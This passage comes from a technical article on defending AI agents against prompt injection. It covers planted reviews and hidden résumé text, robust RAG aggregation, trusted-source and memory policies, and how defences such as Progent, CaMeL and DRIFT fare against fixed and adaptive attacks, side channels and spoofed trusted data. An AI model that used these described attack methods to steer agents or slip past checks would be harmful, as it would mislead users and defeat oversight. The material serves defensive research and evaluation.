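They argue for these designs without measuring them. The closest working version is Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, whose planning model sees the reviews only as median scores. Its attack success rate was zero, but the test was narrow. The shop had no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o and added a command to one of them. They ruled misleading reviews out of scope. The planning model also reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description, which the seller usually writes in a real shop. A command placed there would reach the model that makes the purchase.

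### How far one review can move the result

If a hotel has $n$ ratings between $a$ and $b$, and an attacker controls $m$ of them, the attacker can move the mean by at most

$$\frac{m(b-a)}{n}$$

Changing one of 50 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 moves the mean by at most $4/50 = 0.08$, and changing ten moves it by at most 0.8. No such bound exists when a model reads all 50 reviews in one context, because a single injection can decide the answer. In Zendel and colleagues' tests, four planted reviews on a page of 120 usually succeeded. If the other 116 ratings averaged 4, four planted ratings of 1 would lower the mean only to 3.9.

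A small shift can still change the ranking. Hotels near the top of a list often differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so an attacker who raises one of them by 0.8 can probably put it first. Attackers usually add reviews instead of changing existing ones, so the effect also depends on the current mean. For a hotel with 50 ratings averaging 4, ten extra ratings of 5 raise the mean to 4.17, while ten extra ratings of 1 lower it to 3.5. Attacking a well-rated competitor therefore changes the mean three times as much here as self-praise does, though the attacker has to repeat the attack for each competitor.

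The bound also depends on having many ratings. For a new hotel with four reviews, changing one can move the mean by a full point. A designer can require a minimum number of reviews before a hotel can rank first, or show the number of reviews beside the score.

Jacob and colleagues use the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. As long as fewer than half the ratings are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. But a few false ratings can still shift it sharply when opinion is almost evenly divided. Suppose 24 guests rate a hotel 3 and 26 rate it 4, so the median is 4. Changing two of the fours to ones lowers the median to 3, while the mean falls by only 0.12.

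The protection comes from isolating the reviews from one another and combining them carefully, and a narrow output format can't replace either. If a quarantined model reads all the reviews together and chooses among eight hotels by returning a single digit from 1 to 8, its output carries only $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the planning model is safe from hidden commands. But those three bits are the entire recommendation, and one planted review could determine all of them.

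### When one person writes the whole document

Averaging works only if many people write about the same thing. A résumé has one author, who badly wants a good score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce here too, with an isolated model that scores each résumé or extracts fixed fields such as years of experience. An applicant then can't discredit the other applicants but can still inflate their own result. In the formula above, $m = n = 1$, so the attacker can move the score across its full range.

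The shared context that this design avoids is easy to exploit. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten equally qualified résumés to rank together, with one sentence added to one of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a sentence praising the candidate raised them 4.2 places on average, and an outright command raised them 4.1. With GPT-4o-mini, praise raised the candidate only 0.6 places, but a command raised them 2.4. When half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, a command raised a less experienced candidate 6.5 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2.

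The advantage shrank as more candidates added the text, and nearly vanished once about 80% of the résumés contained it. Baxi and colleagues did not test isolation, and both models are now old. Isolation would remove the direct comparison with other applicants, but praise could still raise the score a model gives a résumé on its own.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés collected by the recruiting company hireEZ. About 1% contained text meant to influence the screening but hidden from human readers, for example in white letters on a white page. Over 90% of these injections gave no instruction and instead added skills or experience. A model that extracts fixed fields would still report the invented skills.

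Hidden text can be detected, though, because the machine reads something the person doesn't. One of the detectors that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built uses a model to compare an image of each page with the text extracted from the file and flags anything missing from the image. The same idea should help a travel assistant. If it read only what a visitor to a web page can see, it would avoid most of the injected commands that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, although it would still read false claims in plain view.

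*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines such filtering with a marked-off block for the applicant's text, which the developer's instructions label as data. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, filters alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, and the marked block stopped all of them. But the screener was a simulation programmed to obey only text outside the block, so the block was almost certain to work. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on Spotlighting, a similar method, showed that real models do follow instructions inside marked text.

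A hotel's own description resembles a résumé, because one provider writes all of it. Isolation still limits what the provider can do, because an isolated reader that returns only a score can't see the user's notes or address the user. The personal sales pitch in Wang and colleagues' experiment depended on the assistant's access to those notes. The provider can still get the reader to return a perfect score, so the designer should give that score little weight, or take facts such as price and room size from fields that the booking site verifies.

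### When honest sources disagree

A web search returns articles instead of ratings, and articles can't be averaged. Researchers have studied this problem for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search step. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into small groups and have a model answer from each group separately. In one version, software then counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the keywords with high counts, and gives only those to a model that writes the final answer. A planted passage can affect only its own group's answer, however often it repeats the attacker's word.

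Because the attacker's influence is limited in this way, Xiang and colleagues can sometimes prove that the final answer will stay correct whatever the planted passages contain. They proved this for 38% of one set of news questions. Without an attack, their system answered 71% of that set correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Across their experiments, the success rate of the attacks they tried fell from over 90% to about 10%. They used models from 2023 and mostly let the attacker plant one passage in ten.

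They also state that any such method needs more useful honest passages than malicious ones, because otherwise even a careful person couldn't get the right answer from the passages alone.

Recommendations need a stronger condition than factual answers do, because honest sources largely agree about the name of the highest mountain but may each prefer a different hotel. Suppose an assistant reads ten articles, three of which an attacker has written to promote the same hotel. The seven honest articles could name seven different hotels, and the attacker's hotel would win with three mentions to one for each of the others. To be safe from three planted articles, the assistant needs at least four honest ones that recommend the same hotel.

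Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, object that counting keywords throws away too much information. Their system also answers from each document separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The main model writes its answer using the full text of that set. They proved that the chance of a malicious document getting into the set shrinks toward zero as the number of documents grows, provided that attackers control at most a fifth of the documents and the second model makes few enough mistakes.

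Disagreement among honest articles is also a problem here, because if the checker treats two different hotel recommendations as a contradiction, the three planted articles could be the largest set that agrees. The main model also reads the full text of any planted document that gets past the checker, so an injection in it could still work.

Shen and colleagues trust search rankings, arguing that search engines have spent over two decades making their top results hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings because attackers can influence them. For recommendations, Xiang's group seems more likely to be right. In Luo and Chen's tests, strangers could often add text to the top result, and an altered page did the most damage in that position.

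Later work still assumes that planted documents are a small minority. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) tests its method for combining documents on eight texts, one of them poisoned. That may be reasonable for an encyclopedia question, but it is less so for a question about a small hotel, where the owner's website, a paid article and a few reviews could be most of what a search finds.

### What a score leaves out

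A guest may write that the rooms facing the street are unbearable and those facing the courtyard are silent. If that review is reduced to a quietness score of 3, the user won't learn to ask for a courtyard room. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention the related problem that somebody has to choose the categories in advance, and a user who doesn't know the product may miss an important one. They suggest letting a model propose categories first. The model should do this without reading the reviews, because planted text could otherwise influence what the agent measures.

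Averaging also hides rare but serious reports. If one guest in 50 reports a carbon monoxide leak, the average falls by at most 0.08, although a sensible adviser would want to know about the leak. Letting one such report exclude a hotel would again allow the attack that worked in Zendel and colleagues' tests. A reasonable compromise is to have the quarantined model return a yes-or-no field for safety problems and have software show the user how many reviews reported one. The user can then ask the hotel about the problem, and the ranking doesn't change.

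### Restricting answers to trusted sources

Reading only trusted sources would keep strangers' text out of the answer, but it requires deciding what each source can be trusted about. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) classes planted content as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it contains a command. For example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the shop's order record, which shows $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims that $1,074.99 is due. That claim is an injection because the buyer may describe the damage but has no authority over the amount. If the buyer lies about the damage itself, the researchers call the lie misinformation, which ordinarily takes independent evidence to detect.

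For hotels, this suggests trusting each source only on certain questions. The agent can take the price from the booking system, check-in times from the hotel, and reports of how well guests slept from the guests. It shouldn't take a hotel's word that it is the quietest in Lisbon, or let one hotel's description affect another hotel's score.

The researchers built 90 cases of this kind in office work, software development and online shopping. In each case, the user's request made clear what should settle the decision, and the planted text argued for the same harmful result in up to six ways. The table shows three of these, averaged over five models, including GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

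| Defence | Success of a planted goal | Success of a false reading of a value | Success of a false statement of fact | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's injection remover | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

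The defence that deletes suspicious text fully removed 78–85% of the planted goals on the two models the researchers examined closely, but only 26–34% of the false facts and false readings. Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent can make, barely helped because the harmful call was usually one the task required, but with a wrong amount or message.

CaMeL's policies in this test accepted values such as amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, so its row comes closest here to measuring the effect of restricting an agent to trusted sources. Attacks almost never worked, but the agent completed only about one task in seven. Some attacks probably failed only because the agent didn't get far enough to do any harm. The cases also concern actions, such as refunds and access rights, so the loss in completed tasks could be quite different for an assistant that only gives advice.

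A designer can also ask the model to focus on certain facts, but this is much weaker than enforcing that focus. Paeng tried this on the earbud recommendations in which a planted command had made Claude Opus 4.6 avoid the promoted product. Telling the model to rely on listed specifications such as battery life and price helped more than warning it about injections, but the product regained only part of its original recommendation rate. The specifications also came from the same documents as the command, so a seller who lied about battery life would still benefit.

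### Showing the user where a recommendation came from

If an answer has to include untrusted text, the agent can at least mark it. Costa and colleagues suggest displaying the integrity label in the user interface. However, they evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, which has no human users, so their results don't show whether people would act on the label. Every recommendation based on reviews would also carry the same "untrusted" label, and people tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

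More specific information should help more, such as how many reviews support a claim and who could have written them. Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens gives this some support. People who saw an action's consequences and the origin of its data approved far fewer unsafe requests than people who saw only a short description. But the study covered actions such as sending files, where the user's explicit instruction made the right answer clear, and a hotel recommendation has no such instruction to check against. Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books also suggests that people don't notice steering on their own.

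Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider having the model cite a passage from the reviews for each advantage and drawback. This gives the user more work, because they have to read and count the reviews to learn whether a citation represents one guest or a hundred. Attackers can also see which kinds of passage get cited and write more of them. Luo and Chen found that models invented praise that wasn't on the pages, which suggests also having software confirm that each quoted passage appears in the review.

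The most serious weakness is that citations show why the agent recommended a hotel, but not why it rejected the others. A planted review that discredits a competitor may therefore never appear in the answer. Listing the rejected hotels, with the reason for each and the number of reviews behind it, would expose such a review. If four anonymous reviews ruled out the best-rated hotel in the city, the user would know to check them.

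### Keeping strangers' text out of memory

Planted text can influence every later recommendation if the assistant saves it. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues' threat model treats stored memory as untrusted, along with web pages and emails. Many assistants instead load their notes as trusted background knowledge about the user.

Since saving a note is usually a tool call, the designer can put a policy on it. The strictest rule allows a save only if no untrusted text has influenced the conversation. This is FIDES's trusted-action policy applied to memory. Under this rule, after reading a single hotel review, the assistant could not save anything until the next session. A looser rule lets it fill in fixed fields, such as a preference for quiet rooms, but not save free text or company names. If the designer wants to allow free text, the note should keep the label of the conversation it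 came from, so that opening the note later makes the new conversation untrusted too.

These rules all depend on knowing what the user actually wrote. A request from a "Summarize with AI" button looks like the user's own words, so the software has to either record that the request came through a link and treat it as untrusted, or show the user the exact note it would store and ask first.

The evidence for limiting memory in this way is indirect. Seo and colleagues' results show how strongly an opinion planted in memory can steer answers, and Fei and colleagues' experiments show why summaries need to keep the label. Neither group measured how much less helpful an assistant becomes when it can't save what it reads. For hotel recommendations the loss is probably small, because the assistant can look up reviews again and the preferences worth remembering come from the user.

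## Testing whether the restrictions hold

A well-designed restriction can still fail in a working agent. A developer may have forgotten to label a tool, or the rules may be so strict that users turn them off. To check whether a restriction holds, a tester gives the agent realistic tasks, plants text in the material it reads, and records what the agent does and what it tells the user.

### What to measure

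Attack success rate is the obvious measure, but researchers calculate it differently, so a reported zero means little without knowing which attacks they counted. Lim and colleagues, who built SPILLWAY, count an attack only if the harmful call ran, because a blocked call still appears in the transcript. They then exclude attacks aimed at a recipient the user had already named and attacks that only add content. SPILLWAY's attack success rate on AgentDojo was zero with or without these exclusions. ROPE had successful attacks in six of 12 combinations of model and workplace before the exclusions and in three after them.

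Utility should be measured both with and without an attack, because an attacker who can't hijack an agent may still be able to stop it from working. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector PromptGuard 2 on an agent running GPT-4o. The agent completed 60.0% of its tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack, because the detector discards the entire tool result when it finds an injection.

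A defence can also leave many decisions to the user. If a script approves every request during a test, the results don't show how many requests a real person would have to judge. Kolluri and colleagues' approval load is an existing measure that can be used to count them.

Defenses can add both model calls and running time, but the one that adds more calls doesn't always add more time. Lim and colleagues measured both on harmless Slack tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B. Progent added 8.7 model calls per task but only 1.6 seconds. MELON, which reruns the task with the user's request hidden to see whether the agent still makes the same calls, added 5.3 model calls and 4.9 seconds. DRIFT added 9.9 model calls and 9.9 seconds.

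None of these measures shows whether planted text has changed a recommendation. Lim and colleagues list an injected recommendation as a security event, but their guarantee covers only where messages and payments go. To test recommendations, a tester can run the same request many times with planted text on the page and many times with neutral text in its place. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent recommends the attacker's hotel, the effect of the attack is

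$$\Delta = p_{\text{planted}} - p_{\text{neutral}}$$

The neutral runs are necessary because a decent hotel will sometimes come first anyway. The tester should also count how often the best honest option drops out of the answer, since the planted reviews in tests by Zendel and colleagues worked mainly by discrediting competitors.

Small tests can detect only large effects. With 50 runs of each type and rates around 20%, the 95% margin of error on $\Delta$ is about 16 percentage points. Narrowing it to five points takes about 500 runs of each type.

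### What zero successful attacks can prove

If $n$ independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Lim and colleagues apply this formula to SPILLWAY. For their smallest combination of model and workplace, with 105 attacks, the limit is 2.8%. For all 2,847 attacks together it is 0.1%.

The limit applies only to more attacks of the same kind. All 2,847 attacks used one standard template, which other researchers wrote before SPILLWAY existed. SPILLWAY's filter has a rule that removes text in exactly that template. Without the filter, SPILLWAY's check on recipients still kept the score at zero on one of the three models, which is better evidence.

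An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees whether it worked, and keeps what gets through, instead of drawing from a fixed set. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes for PIGuard, a detector. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, none of 389 fixed attacks succeeded, which by the formula would limit the true rate to about 0.8%. An automated attacker that revised its text based on the results then succeeded 28.0% of the time.

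Developers seldom test their restrictions with automated searches for injected text that works. Wang and colleagues found such searches in 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, but defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on attacks written by hand.

A test can also show no successful attacks because the model itself resists them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and two models from 2026. The standard attack failed in all 20 cases on each model even without a defence, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. It reduced task completion from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

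One solution is to assume that the attacker already controls the model and test only the restrictions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) put an AgentDojo agent in an isolated compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and gave the compartment only the functions each task needed. Under attack, the model requested functions outside its compartment 2,095 times, and the kernel refused every request. In another test, a script simulated an attacker in full control of the agent. The result of this kind of test doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the functions the agent is allowed to use.

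### Progent and its adaptive test

Progent is a useful case because several groups have tested it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed it to limit each agent to the tool calls its task requires. It works like this:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what details. If the user wants the Lisbon booking emailed to Ana, a rule might allow email only to Ana's address.
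2. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each tool result, the model can propose new rules. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether they would allow anything the old rules did not.
4. If they only narrow what the agent can do, they take effect immediately. If they widen it, they need approval. The designer can have a person decide, or set the system to refuse or accept every such change.

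If $P_i$ is the set of calls permitted at step $i$, then $P_{i+1} \subseteq P_i$ unless someone approves a change. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an injection fools the model that proposes the rules.

Progent doesn't track where data came from, so a rule that allows payments to any account applies whether the account number came from the user or from a planted bill. The approval step is also weak, because the model that proposes new rules takes tool results as input, and an injection can lead it to propose rules that grant more access.

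In the developers' own tests, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The developers also tried adaptive attacks on the model that updates the rules, with a simulated user who approved everything. Narisetty and colleagues report that these attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

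In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces, allowed Progent to widen its rules during a task, and repeated the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten one aimed at the model that updates the rules. The averages were:

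| Workplace | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

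Progent stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. But the agent completed far fewer tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

The 2.6% is weak evidence that Progent can resist an adaptive attacker, because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one and so was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes to get the text past the rules made it less effective at steering the agent. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better in each workplace, which would have given a mean of 4.8%. The office suite also lowers all the averages, because the model didn't follow planted text there even without a defence. In the bank and Slack alone, attack success was about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

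The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, including the weak model, the single attack and the small number of tasks. They also left out the travel agency because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops there. They have a commercial interest in the result because they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent. However, they published code settings and variation between runs, and they call their finding preliminary.

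### Automated attackers and newer models

Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo is a harder test. Its attacker is a language model that gets six rounds to improve its injected text for each goal. The attacker gets no information about which defence it faces, only a count of how many of its attempts worked. Someone who posts a malicious hotel review and waits to see whether bookings arrive would have roughly the same information. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers much more information and computing power, but didn't test any defence that limits an agent's tool calls from outside the model.

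The table shows results for two of the five models in Ma and colleagues' main tests, over AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel workplaces:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
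| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The adaptive figure is sometimes lower because Ma and colleagues required the attacker to write new text even when the fixed attack would have worked better.

PIGuard's protection depended heavily on the attack, while that of the defences that restrict tool calls varied much less. This is the best evidence so far that restrictions outside the model hold up better than detectors. Among the defences that restrict tool calls, DRIFT's protection varied most, with attack success more than doubling on both models. DRIFT also relies most on a model to judge what is suspicious. All the attacks that got past CaMeL on GPT-5.4-mini were in the travel agency scenario, possibly because one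 of the attacker's goals there is only to plant praise in the answer.

Ma and colleagues describe their results against Progent and DRIFT as lower bounds on what the attacker might achieve with more effort. To save money, they let it practise against versions that used a cheaper checking model than the one in the final test. The same research group also developed ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard.

Lim and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini by replaying texts from PISmith, an attacker that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time with no defence, 9.6% with Progent, 6.4% with DRIFT, 0.7% with ROPE and 0.6% with SPILLWAY. Replayed attacks vary more than a single template, but they can't adapt to the defence being tested.

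Stronger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ma and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a frontier model that resisted the fixed attack more than 90% of the time on its own. With PIGuard added, no fixed attack succeeded, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Adding PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

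The wording of the user's request also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. A request to change an address to one the user states leaves nothing open. "Pay this bill" requires the agent to take the amount and account from the bill, and "do everything on my to-do list" lets anyone who can write on the list choose the actions. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases for the first type of request, 63.9% for the second and 87.5% for the third.

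An overall average can hide this. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, adaptive attacks against Progent succeeded 4.6% of the time overall, but they succeeded in five of the 24 cases that left the action open. Twenty-four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is a good reason to report each type of task separately.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

AgentDojo also makes defences look more usable than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Costa and colleagues had classed about 20 as data dependent, but they included tasks where the tools are predictable and only the details depend on the data. On either count, an agent that sticks to its first plan can complete most of the tasks.

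All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require the agent to adapt. They involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. Each task also includes a third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that ignores all such instructions will fail the task.

AgentDyn also tries to place attacks more realistically. In AgentDojo, planted text can appear in the main text of a person's own website, where an outsider normally couldn't write. AgentDyn puts it in the page's advertising banner instead.

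They tested 12 models, using a fixed attack. These are the results for three of them, with task completion measured when nobody attacked:

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Attack success | GPT-5.1: tasks completed | Attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 61.7% | 5.0% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
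| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDyn is zero, but it also completes none of the tasks, and an agent that did nothing would score the same. Its program is fixed, so it can't add a step when a page requires a login. AgentDyn gives the agent about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and Progent failed because the model that writes its rules made mistakes with so many. The mistakes built up over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

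On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent cut task completion by 55 percentage points to prevent an attack that succeeded only 0.9% of the time without it. Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is old and that newer models have probably been trained on it. The 0.9% therefore doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 would do against an adaptive attacker, and these figures alone aren't enough reason to leave Progent out.

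The same caution applies to the defence they found most practical, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. It completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always got past it.

AgentDyn also puts defences that rely on human approval at a disadvantage. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to complete every task without asking. In ordinary use, a person could approve an unexpected login, and several of these defences are designed to work that way. AgentDyn also consists entirely of the kind of task that suits CaMeL least. The best test set for a particular agent is a sample of its own users' requests, with injected text only in places where outsiders could write.

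### Side channels

A *side channel* reveals information through something other than the data an agent sends, such as whether it performed a certain step or how long it took. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. One leaked information through an indirect dependency between values, and the other through errors that an attacker could trigger. The developers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation reduces, and concluded that CaMeL remains vulnerable to side-channel attacks.

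The language CaMeL uses for its programs is part of the difficulty. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that even a restricted form of Python has features, such as its error handling, that make it hard to work out in advance where information can flow. It proposes a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on loops. CaMeL also has a strict mode that tracks some of these indirect flows, but it completes considerably fewer tasks in that mode.

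A tester can look for side channels without knowing how an attacker would use them. They run the same task with two different sets of private data, keep everything public the same, and compare what an outsider could observe: which sites the agent contacted, in what order, how often, and with what delays. A consistent difference means private data is affecting something an outsider can see. The comparison needs many runs because a model's choices vary even when the data stays the same. It will also flag differences the designer is willing to accept.

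### Untrusted data that passes for trusted data

Software can keep an email's sender separate from its body, but the model receives both as text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that planted text can make a model confuse the two and, for example, treat a message as if it came from a trusted colleague.

The injected content doesn't need to contain a command. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information about who said what. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in several products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and reported it to the products' makers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

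They then added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2, alongside 935 ordinary injections. The ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no defence and at most 0.7% of the time with any of the defences, so on the usual benchmark even the undefended agent would have looked almost perfectly secure. The new attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. A detector caught none of them, and Progent let through 22.2%.

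CaMeL's results show why testers should check the software as well as the design. With its normal policies, 23.1% of the new attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 25.0% with no policies. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from values the quarantined model extracted from tool results. In strict mode, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% with no defense.

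A simpler measure was to add a random code to the names of data fields so that outsiders couldn't imitate them. This cut the attack success rate to 28.7% with little loss of utility. It didn't help when the agent had to process a whole list, for example to add up transactions, because the agent included the false entry anyway.

Human approval was unreliable here too. In one attack on coding agents, the user had to approve the final action, but the explanation on the screen repeated the model's incorrect account of what had happened, so the action looked safe. A tester should check whether the approval screen is based on the software's records or on the model's output.

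### Signs that a defence is failing

Some failures appear only after release, when real users and real outsiders start to behave in ways the test set didn't include. Four signs are worth monitoring:

- Labels are missing or disappear. Some tools have no label, or an untrusted value becomes trusted after a model extracts or summarises it.
- Attackers are misusing permitted tools. Every call in the log obeys the rules, but messages to approved recipients contain links, account numbers or requests that the user never supplied.
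- People approve requests by habit, including harmless test requests that they ought to refuse.
- Users are switching the defence off. More sessions run without it, or people replace narrow rules with ones that allow everything because the agent can't otherwise finish their work.
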